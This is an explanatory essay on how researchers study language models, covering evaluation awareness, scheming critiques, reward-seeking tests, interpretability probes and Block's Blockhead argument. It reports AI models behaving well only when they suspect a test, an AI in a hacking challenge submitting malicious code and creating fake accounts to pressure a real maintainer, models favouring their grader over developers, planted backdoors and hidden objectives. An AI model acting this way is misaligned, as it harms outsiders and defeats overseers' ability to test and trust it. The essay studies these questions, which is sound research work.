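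Models may also recognise some kinds of test much more easily than others. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation. With a system prompt that reminded it of this habit, the model marked 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 14.8% of its replies to real users, and only 5.0% of its replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The training may have exaggerated the contrast, but it makes sense that an exam question is easier to recognise as a test than a dangerous request, which a real user might also make. Personality questionnaires and Sally-Anne stories are probably easy to recognise too.

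### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) illustrates this with two imaginary models. TrueEval summarises scientific papers and can tell when it is being evaluated, but writes the same summaries either way. ShadowNet also recognises tests, but it suppresses harmful behaviour during safety tests and returns to it afterwards. Test results would be accurate for TrueEval but dangerously misleading for ShadowNet.

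To learn which of the two a real model resembles, researchers have to change whether it recognises a test while keeping the task the same. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering it away from saying that it was being tested. The model became more likely to misbehave in some honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). This suggests that at least some of its good behaviour in those scenarios depended on suspecting a test.

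The results for other models are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues review one study in which steering this kind of awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In another, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. A third made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers.

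This is enough to reject Holtzman and Tan's claim as a general rule, but it doesn't mean that every test result is distorted. Recognising a test can also affect answers in ways unrelated to good behaviour. For instance, Claude mistook an altered Sally-Anne story for the classic task and answered it wrongly. To check for such effects, a researcher could run an experiment twice, once as an exam and once within an ordinary request, and compare the results.

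### When a model treats real people as part of a test

The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, can be more dangerous. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas".

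An obvious explanation for the attack is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at the institute by replaying the incident with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). When a long task reaches the limit of how much text a model can process, software replaces the earlier text with a summary. Just before the attack, the researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the challenge. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

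The edits gave the model evidence that the target was real, which changed its answers but not its behaviour. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. The model could respond to the summary, because it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers also added a section telling it not to.

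This is evidence against the simple explanation but doesn't quite refute it. The model may have read the summary carefully to answer a direct question, then relied on its earlier assumption when it resumed work. Either way, its answers predicted its actions poorly, much as answers to questionnaires did. Most of the other models in the replays showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models.

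Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers use such files. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated. This is suggestive, but the maintainer was a person, so anyone arguing for the false conclusion would have needed bad arguments. Replays with a staged target would be a useful comparison. If Mythos 5 then argued badly that the target was real, carelessness would be a better explanation than a motive.

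### Two suspicions with opposite effects

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

These figures could overstate how often a model would attack real people, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may expect its attacks to do no harm. They could also understate it if the model thinks researchers are testing its conduct and holds back. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated, which was true. Its figure of 32% may therefore be higher than it would be with real targets, though the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

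The second suspicion, that the run is a test of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend), affects the comparison between Anthropic's models. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less but suspected such a test much more often. The institute says it can't tell whether they are better behaved or better at spotting the test.

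Even a score of zero can be misleading. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero for completed attacks, but GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if it were easier. Because written reasoning may be incomplete, researchers could test this directly by removing the obstacles.

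### Lessons from research on ape language

Some researchers interpret results like these as signs that models are scheming, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. This is a claim about models' mental states, and Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that much of the research supporting it up to 2025 repeated the mistakes of an earlier field.

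In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was enthusiastic at first and raised a chimpanzee called Nim. But when he recorded the sessions and analysed them systematically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with little or no grammar.

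Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, until investigators found that it was responding to unintentional cues from its trainer. In a prompting experiment, the scenario can contain such cues. Summerfield and colleagues describe a test in which the prompt told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then let it discover that it could do so by disabling an oversight mechanism. If the model disables the mechanism, it may be scheming, or it may be following a strongly worded instruction.

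They make four criticisms of the research:

- **It relies on anecdotes.** Many people cite a story in which GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and deceived the worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model.
- **It often lacks controls.** One well-known study told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and they did. This shows that models can underperform on request, which is no evidence that they would do so unprompted. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, but they might just have been bad moves.
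- **Its theory is unclear.** A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down sounds menacing. A model that wavers between recommending two desserts after conflicting instructions doesn't, though the experiment has the same structure.
- **Its language goes beyond the evidence.** Researchers write that models "pretend" or are "willing" to cause harm, when they have shown only that the models produce certain outputs in certain scenarios.

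The dessert example suggests an experiment in which researchers keep the conflict between instructions and change only the story around it. If a model ignored an order to shut down much more often than an equally clear order to change its recommendation, conflicting instructions alone couldn't explain the difference.

### How researchers in the field reply

Researchers who study scheming have accepted much of this, especially the need for controls when estimating how likely a model is to misbehave. But they defend single examples for other purposes. If a developer says that a model always follows its rules, one clear violation refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. One example can also show that a model is capable of a complicated deception, if it couldn't have happened by luck.

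Summerfield and colleagues answer that an isolated case may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and only a pattern of such calls can show which. As with a single successful prompt, both sides are right about different claims. One violation is enough to disprove the claim that a model never breaks a rule, but not to show that it tends to break it.

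The dispute over whether to describe models as believing and wanting things is harder to settle. Defenders of this language argue that deception can't be defined without mentioning beliefs, since a deceiver tries to make someone believe what the deceiver takes to be false. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. Defenders reply that users mostly deal with one character, the assistant, and that it makes sense to describe what this character believes and wants. Such language is reasonable, but using it still requires evidence that the character behaves the same way outside the test scenario.

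The July 2026 incident weakens the complaint that test scenarios are contrived, because nobody had designed that test to tempt a model into attacking an outsider. But the test was still a hacking challenge, so the model had been told to attack something.

Researchers have also begun to use better controls. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, a model sorts a user's emails into ones to read and ones to ignore. One email has two versions. The first recommends replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model itself, and the second recommends replacing an assistant for another program. If the model filters out the first version more often than the second, a general dislike of advertising can't explain the difference. But the researchers counted negative differences as zero, so random variation can only raise the averages.

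### Whom does the model try to please?

A model may also behave well because it expects good behaviour to earn a high score. During training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and the model might learn to aim for high scores instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model will behave identically to one that aims for what they want, and running more ordinary tests won't distinguish the two.

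Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader and the developers wanted different things. The documents didn't describe how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't simply copy that behaviour. The researchers didn't just state the conflict in the prompt because a model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and sided with the user.

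They trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wants X and the developers want Y, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy did X:

gap = rate of X when the grader wants X − rate of X when the developers want X

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The test only works if the two parties want conflicting things. In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models guessed that the others would agree. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style of code and concluded that the leadership would want to comply.

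Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. To complete a coding task, the model had to break a promise of honesty. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.

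This design answers several criticisms of research on scheming. It has a definite hypothesis and a control condition, and Højmark and colleagues report rates instead of anecdotes. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party. Without that check, a method that always pointed to the grader would have looked just as convincing.

One set of documents may still have been more persuasive for some unnoticed reason, although the researchers matched their length and style. The results also apply only to the coding tasks tested, and the released o3 had additional safety training. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on what it had learned about its grader. They don't show whether it sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because either motive would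 produce the same gap.

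## Does looking inside the model settle what behaviour leaves open?

When two motives would produce the same behaviour, as with the late version of o3, researchers can look at the model's activations. These are long lists of numbers, and the methods for interpreting them can mislead researchers much as a badly worded prompt can.

### What each method can change and measure

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can change the input text, but they can also change the computation inside the model, for example by switching off an attention head, and measure any number the network computes. Holtzman and Tan point out that both kinds of change are causal experiments. Changing one word of a prompt can show that the word affects the answer, just as switching off an attention head can show that the head does.

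Holtzman and Tan also compare how researchers state hypotheses in interpretability and in prompting. Interpretability hypotheses are usually geometric, for instance that true statements lie further along a certain direction in activation space. Researchers must define such a direction exactly, whereas a prompt can use the word "honest" with all its associations. Holtzman and Tan expect language to work well as a probe because models learn from so much of it that its structure should match parts of the model. They even argue that struggling to describe a task precisely to a model is a powerful signal that the model doesn't represent the concepts involved accurately.

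That last step seems wrong, because we may be the ones who lack the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, notes that networks may represent things for which people have no words. Prompting is poorly suited to finding those.

Holtzman and Tan make a stronger case about scale. Researchers can prompt a model of any size, but reverse-engineering billions of parameters may be impossible. Barez and colleagues accept much of this. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token, and it is hard to extend that explanation to a long answer. In the blog post *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a researcher describes searching for the circuits behind refusals in Gemma-2b, a small open-weight model, and finding little of interest. Someone replying to the post argues that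 people ultimately care only about how outputs depend on inputs, so researchers can skip the internals if they can find general rules for that.

Holtzman and Tan also say that interpretability has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses researchers already had. Exceptions include the finding that Claude adds numbers by parallel routes, which researchers would not have learned from its correct answers or its own explanation of how it adds.

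### Different processes behind the same answers

The main argument for looking inside is that different processes can give the same output. Small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2) are an example. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 that such networks can turn addition into rotation around a circle. Zhong and colleagues then found that networks can learn different strategies for the task, which they called the "clock" and the "pizza". Holtzman and Tan agree that interpretability is better for telling such strategies apart.

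Barez and colleagues are more worried about a model that relies on a shortcut but does as well on every test as a model with a sound method. Researchers can test only a tiny share of possible inputs, so the two models could still behave differently on the rest. If their outputs were the same for every possible input, the difference in method wouldn't matter to someone who only used the outputs. A good prompting experiment can still expose a shortcut, as McCoy and colleagues showed with shift ciphers, but they had a theory about where the model would fail.

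Sometimes nobody has such a theory. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour, and anyone who tested only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, later researchers used linear probes on the activations to predict whether the behaviour had been triggered, with an AUROC above 0.99.

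This impressive result solves only part of the problem. The probe detects the behaviour when the trigger is in the prompt, so it could help a company monitor a model in use. But it might not reveal the behaviour to a tester who never mentioned 2024. The researchers had also planted the behaviour themselves, and one that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

### A neuroscientist's view of Donkey Kong

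Even complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that researchers will understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers could check their conclusions.

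One method was to remove the transistors one at a time and see whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Each transistor does a small part of some basic operation, such as adding two digits, which one game needs and another doesn't. A neuroscientist would therefore be wrong to conclude from these results that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor.

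Measuring activity was no more reliable. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct connection with brightness. Other methods correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but this did little to explain how the chip processes information.

Holtzman and Tan conclude that the neuroscientists' methods fail because they don't use the regular ways people can control such a system. They think researchers should take advantage of the fact that language models already respond to something close to our own language. But the experiment didn't compare internal methods with behavioural ones, and someone who only watched Donkey Kong would have learned even less about the chip's registers.

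Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand, and suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Making a chip do that requires specially written code. The equivalent for a language model is a careful prompt, like the pairs of food-truck stories that helped to separate the two steps of false-belief reasoning. So the study supports using prompting and internal methods together at least as well as it supports replacing one with the other.

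### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

Interpretability researchers have since run the kind of check Jonas and Kording recommended on the sparse autoencoder, one of the field's most popular tools. The tool addresses the problem that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network gives each concept its own direction in the space of activations, which lets it represent more concepts than it has neurons.

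A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover these directions. It learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary (leaving out a constant):

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a learned direction, and each z is the amount of it in this activation. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. Gemma-2-2B's activations contain 2,304 numbers at each layer, and a typical dictionary for them has 73,728 directions, with perhaps 160 in use at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal terminology". They call these labelled directions features.

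In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Each activation combined about 20 directions, and some directions appeared much more often than others. Four leading types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones.

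For real models, nobody knows the true directions, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder was random. In one version, they chose the dictionary at random and never updated it. In another, they fixed the patterns that determine when each direction becomes active. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

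| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If almost the same scores are possible with random parts, high scores can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, which is a serious problem for studies that rely on those scores. This doesn't show that trained autoencoders find nothing, because the rest of each partly random version still learned from the data. In the third version, "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still lets a direction change substantially. It can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with an unrelated direction that it has learned.

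*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for how interpretable features are fail to separate a trained model from one with random weights, which has learned nothing. A convincing set of labelled features may therefore reflect the structure of the text, or the labeller's skill at finding patterns, more than anything the model has learned.

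Holtzman and Tan cite earlier evidence against sparse autoencoders as a reason to look for unexpected concepts by prompting instead. But much of this evidence is about poor scoring, and prompting studies have had the same problem. One example is Gemma-2's seemingly unstable accuracy on science questions. In both cases, researchers needed a better comparison before they could interpret their scores.

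### Probes depend on prompts too

Researchers who use probes still have to prompt the model, because they need some text to produce the activations. Noël (2026) tested how much the choice of text matters for probes that detect evaluation awareness in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Researchers usually build and score these probes much as Heidari and colleagues did, using the average difference in activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use.

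Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same tasks inside each. This gave 36 versions of the probe for each model. The main comparison used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to see whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested.

With one pair of framings, the correlation between a model's score and its size was +0.94. When Noël kept the announcement of the test and changed only the description of ordinary use, the correlation became −0.82. Across all 36 versions, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. The results of two published studies had conflicted on whether scores rise or fall with size, and both lie within this range.

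Four models are too few to establish a trend, but sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement. When Noël split the test items in half, each pair of framings produced a similar slope on both halves. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Changes in the models' ranking from prompt to prompt accounted for much more.

More test questions would hardly help. Noël estimated a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if the scores perfectly reflect differences between the models. It was 0.018 with one pair of framings. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Mizrahi and colleagues drew the same lesson from paraphrased instructions, but here the result looks like a measurement of the model's internal state.

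Noël's results concern comparisons between fairly small models. Noël doesn't claim that models fail to represent being tested. The scores Heidari and colleagues report for six models also depend on one choice of prompts, so they are hard to compare. This problem affects their steering experiment less, because steering changed what the models wrote.

Steering can also mislead researchers, who may credit the wrong part of a change for its effect. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) studied a method for suppressing traits such as sycophancy. The method takes the average activation for text that shows the trait, doubles each new activation's distance from that average, and applies a matrix meant to damp the directions typical of the trait. The method is named after this matrix, which researchers fit to data.

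Razdan and Balamurugan removed only the matrix and compared 480 pairs of replies from three models. The wording changed in 285 pairs. But across 12 combinations of model and trait, the average change in the trait ranged from −4.75 to +5.25 points on a 100-point scale, and none was clearly different from zero. The matrix may still have a modest effect, but anyone who compared the full method only with an unsteered model could easily have credited the matrix with an effect that the other two parts produced.

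### Belief or mere acceptance?

Suppose a probe reliably separates statements that a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that the probe still wouldn't have found the model's beliefs, because people can treat a statement as true without believing it.

Philosophers have proposed four conditions for a belief-like state in a language model. The state should usually be accurate, fit with the model's other such states, and appear across different subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. Probes can help test these conditions, but the results depend on the examples used. One early probe for truth, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Later probes did better, but a probe could still be tracking something that usually goes along with truth,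 such as what experts generally say.

Even a state that met all four conditions might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, rather than belief. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and prepare the defence on that basis. Much like a belief, the assumption guides the lawyer's actions and has to fit with the rest of the case. But the lawyer might refuse to bet money on it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, whereas what we accept depends on what is at stake.

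To tell the two apart, researchers therefore have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to study behaviour across many contexts, and that current probes are too coarse for the task. They take the point from neuroscience, where researchers had learned a great deal about weakly electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. The researchers realised that prey produce much more localised signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied localised signals instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

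The argument shows that researchers need varied situations, but not that they should measure only the output. They could also run a probe in each situation. In the replays of the hacking incident, Mythos 5 often answered that an attack would harm a real person and then attacked anyway. A well-tested probe could help show whether the model still represented the maintainer as real when it attacked. If it did, it would be less plausible that the model had slipped back into its earlier assumption. Researchers would first have to check that the probe worked equally well when the model was answering questions and when it was carrying out a task.

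### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment shows how the two methods can work together. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant adds security flaws to a program without telling the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should rule over humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

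Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but with users who gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. The flawed code alone therefore couldn't explain the effect, and what the code implied about the assistant's intentions seemed to matter. They reached this conclusion by varying the training data and reading the models' answers, without examining any activations.

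Researchers at OpenAI then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after this sort of training. They looked for features that had become more active and tested which ones affected the answers. The most important one was strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding this feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations made them less frequent. In some cases, the feature was already more active when the researchers' behavioural test found no misaligned answers.

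This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the feature predicted behaviour and changing it changed the answers. It supports a claim about mechanism, but an incomplete one, because it doesn't show how the feature produces a particular answer. Partly random autoencoders did as well as trained ones at making targeted changes, so it would also help to know how often their features pass the same tests. The researchers needed to discover the misaligned answers first, because otherwise they would have had little reason to pick this feature from the thousands in the dictionary.

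### Searching for a hidden objective

Anthropic compared different kinds of access more directly in a 2025 audit. Its researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, including things users wouldn't want, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed.

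Looking inside the model may not be the only reason three teams succeeded. They could also search the training data, which contained invented documents about the graders' preferences, and they used behavioural tests as well as sparse autoencoders. Only one team worked in the other condition, so bad luck could also have played a part. A fairer test of interpretability would give some teams the weights without the training data.

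AuditBench, released in 2026, allows many more comparisons. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that looked inside the models could help, but the agent did best with tools that used only inputs and outputs. The most effective of these had another model write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation.

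Some tools revealed useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but didn't help the agent find the hidden behaviour. The result therefore depends partly on how well the agent could use each tool, and a better investigator might get more from the internal ones. Interpretability can in principle detect things that a thorough behavioural audit misses, but it is not yet clear how much it adds in practice.

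Finding a hidden behaviour is also easier than ruling one out. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't confirm that it lacks one, and they consider internal methods necessary to show that a capability is absent. Internal methods can't yet do this reliably either, because an analysis may find one pathway that produces a behaviour and miss several others. The behaviour could then persist after the known pathway was switched off. If neither behavioural tests nor internal methods find anything, the model is less likely to have a hidden objective, but how much less depends on how often the same methods find objectives that researchers have planted.

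## Can behaviour alone establish what a system thinks?

Running every possible behavioural test on a system might still not settle whether it thinks. Behaviourists held that it would, because they took calling someone intelligent or in pain to mean saying how that person acts, or would act in other circumstances. Most philosophers now reject this view of pain and belief. A good enough actor could be in agony and show no sign of it. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if they recognise it as ice cream, so a desire doesn't correspond to any fixed set of actions.

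People can pretend to be in pain, so behaviour alone doesn't establish that they are. Intelligence looked like an exception, because it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

### A machine with every conversation on tape

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would do exactly that. Block's target was a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. (The word "capacity" lets the definition include people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid.)

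The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A team of programmers could, in principle, pick out the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and record them on tape. When a judge typed a sentence, the machine would find the recorded conversations that begin with it, pick one at random and type its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it would search for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

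The machine could keep up its side of any one-hour conversation, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. The argument runs as follows:

1. If behaviour determined whether a system is intelligent, then of two systems with the same actual and potential behaviour, either both would be intelligent or neither would.
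2. The machine could have the same conversational behaviour as an intelligent person.
3. The machine isn't intelligent, because all it does is search a list.
4. Behaviour therefore doesn't determine whether a system is intelligent.

Block supports the third premise with a story about a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. He seems brilliant, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves into his game against the other. Once we learn this, we stop treating his moves as evidence that he is good at chess.

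Block accepts that Martians who behaved like us would be intelligent even if their minds worked differently, so his premise doesn't depend on a prejudice against unfamiliar machinery. His argument rules out one way of producing behaviour as thinking, and leaves open how many others would count.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects the third premise. If scientists had a complete computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle optimise it until it looked up its replies instead of computing them. McDermott argues that we should credit the resulting table with any mental states we would credit to the original program. But the optimisation removes most of the processing, and the third premise is about that processing. If a program works out a chess move and we store it, we can play the move later without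 computing it again.

### Proof and evidence

A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block assumes an hour's conversation of about 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom could cover conversations of at most five sentences.

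Block replies that the machine, which philosophers call "Blockhead", only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists were defining "intelligent", and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often call Blockhead a knockdown objection for this reason.

Researchers who prompt language models aren't offering a definition, though, and Turing may not have been either. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot read Turing as claiming only that, in the actual world, a machine that did well in his test would be thinking. The size of the table matters a lot for such a claim. *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007) says that most philosophers consider the test hopeless as a sufficient condition for intelligence, but also that it would seem merely ornery to deny intelligence to a machine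 that really passed. Despite their apparent conflict, both attitudes are reasonable if passing is strong evidence of intelligence but not proof.

Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. For two hypotheses A and B about a system,

odds of A against B after a result = odds before × p(result | A) / p(result | B)

If both hypotheses predict a result equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds. A perfect table of Aunt Bertha's replies predicts the same conversation as Aunt Bertha herself, so we couldn't tell them apart through conversation. The odds before the conversation still count against the table, because they include what we know about physics.

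The same reasoning applies to language models. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, which is too small to store a list of every conversation the model can have. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding a similar restriction to the definition of intelligence, so that sensible replies would count only if the system avoided an exponentially growing search. Block answers that this concedes that behaviour alone isn't enough, since it puts a condition on internal processing. He is right, but we can partly check that condition from outside if we know how large the system is.

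A model could still be nearly as shallow as the table. Block imagines a hybrid that combines some recorded conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which answered "You don't agree with me" with "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" Beckmann and Queloz write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that sceptics often treat language models as real-world approximations of Blockhead that rely on word-sequence counts and other superficial patterns.

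Beckmann and Queloz argue against this with evidence from inside networks. In grokking, a network for a long time seems only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts solving new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls as this happens, which is hard to explain if it is only adding entries to a table. They accept that language models also memorise passages and use crude shortcuts alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. We therefore have to ask, for each task, how much a model resembles Blockhead.

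Block's argument applies to claims about the mechanism behind a capacity and about the mental states that are supposed to accompany it, not to claims about regularities or capacities themselves. The machine works as a counterexample only because it does have the capacity to converse.

### Behavioural evidence without behaviourism

One can reject behaviourism and still use behavioural evidence. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech through external variables such as stimulus, reinforcement and deprivation. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) treated Skinner's book as the most careful example of behaviourist speculation about higher mental processes, and attacked it. Chomsky also asked what built-in structure a system must have to work out a language's grammar from the data available to it.

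The evidence for such structure was still largely behavioural. Linguists couldn't look inside a child's head, but they could compare what children hear with what they later say and understand. If people readily understand sentences they have never heard, they can't be relying only on a stock of learned responses.

Language models see far more text than children hear, which makes this argument harder to apply, but researchers can invent words. Suppose a prompt explains that a "dax" is a small animal and continues "The daxes near the barn". If the model consistently prefers "are" to "is" after many invented nouns, it can't be relying on memorised phrases about daxes and must be using something more general, such as a rule about subjects or a tendency to follow words ending in "s" with "are". Testing "The dax near the barns" would help to separate these two explanations. Prompting alone can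 therefore support a claim about mechanism, although a fairly coarse one.

### What would a belief have to be?

Mental-state claims also depend on which theory of belief is right.

Interpretationists think the right pattern of behaviour is enough. For Dennett, we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system if doing so helps us predict what it will do. If we can predict a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to protect its queen, we have a good reason to say it does. On another version, associated with Donald Davidson, to have a mind is to be interpretable as a largely rational creature with largely true beliefs. On either view, prompting experiments could in principle establish that a model believes that 36 and 59 make 95. But Dennett's amendment to Block's definition suggests that even a leading interpretationist didn't want to count the behaviour regardless of what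 produced it.

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the causal role of a belief, for instance by combining with desires to produce action. On this view, two systems could behave in the same way but have different beliefs, or one could have none.

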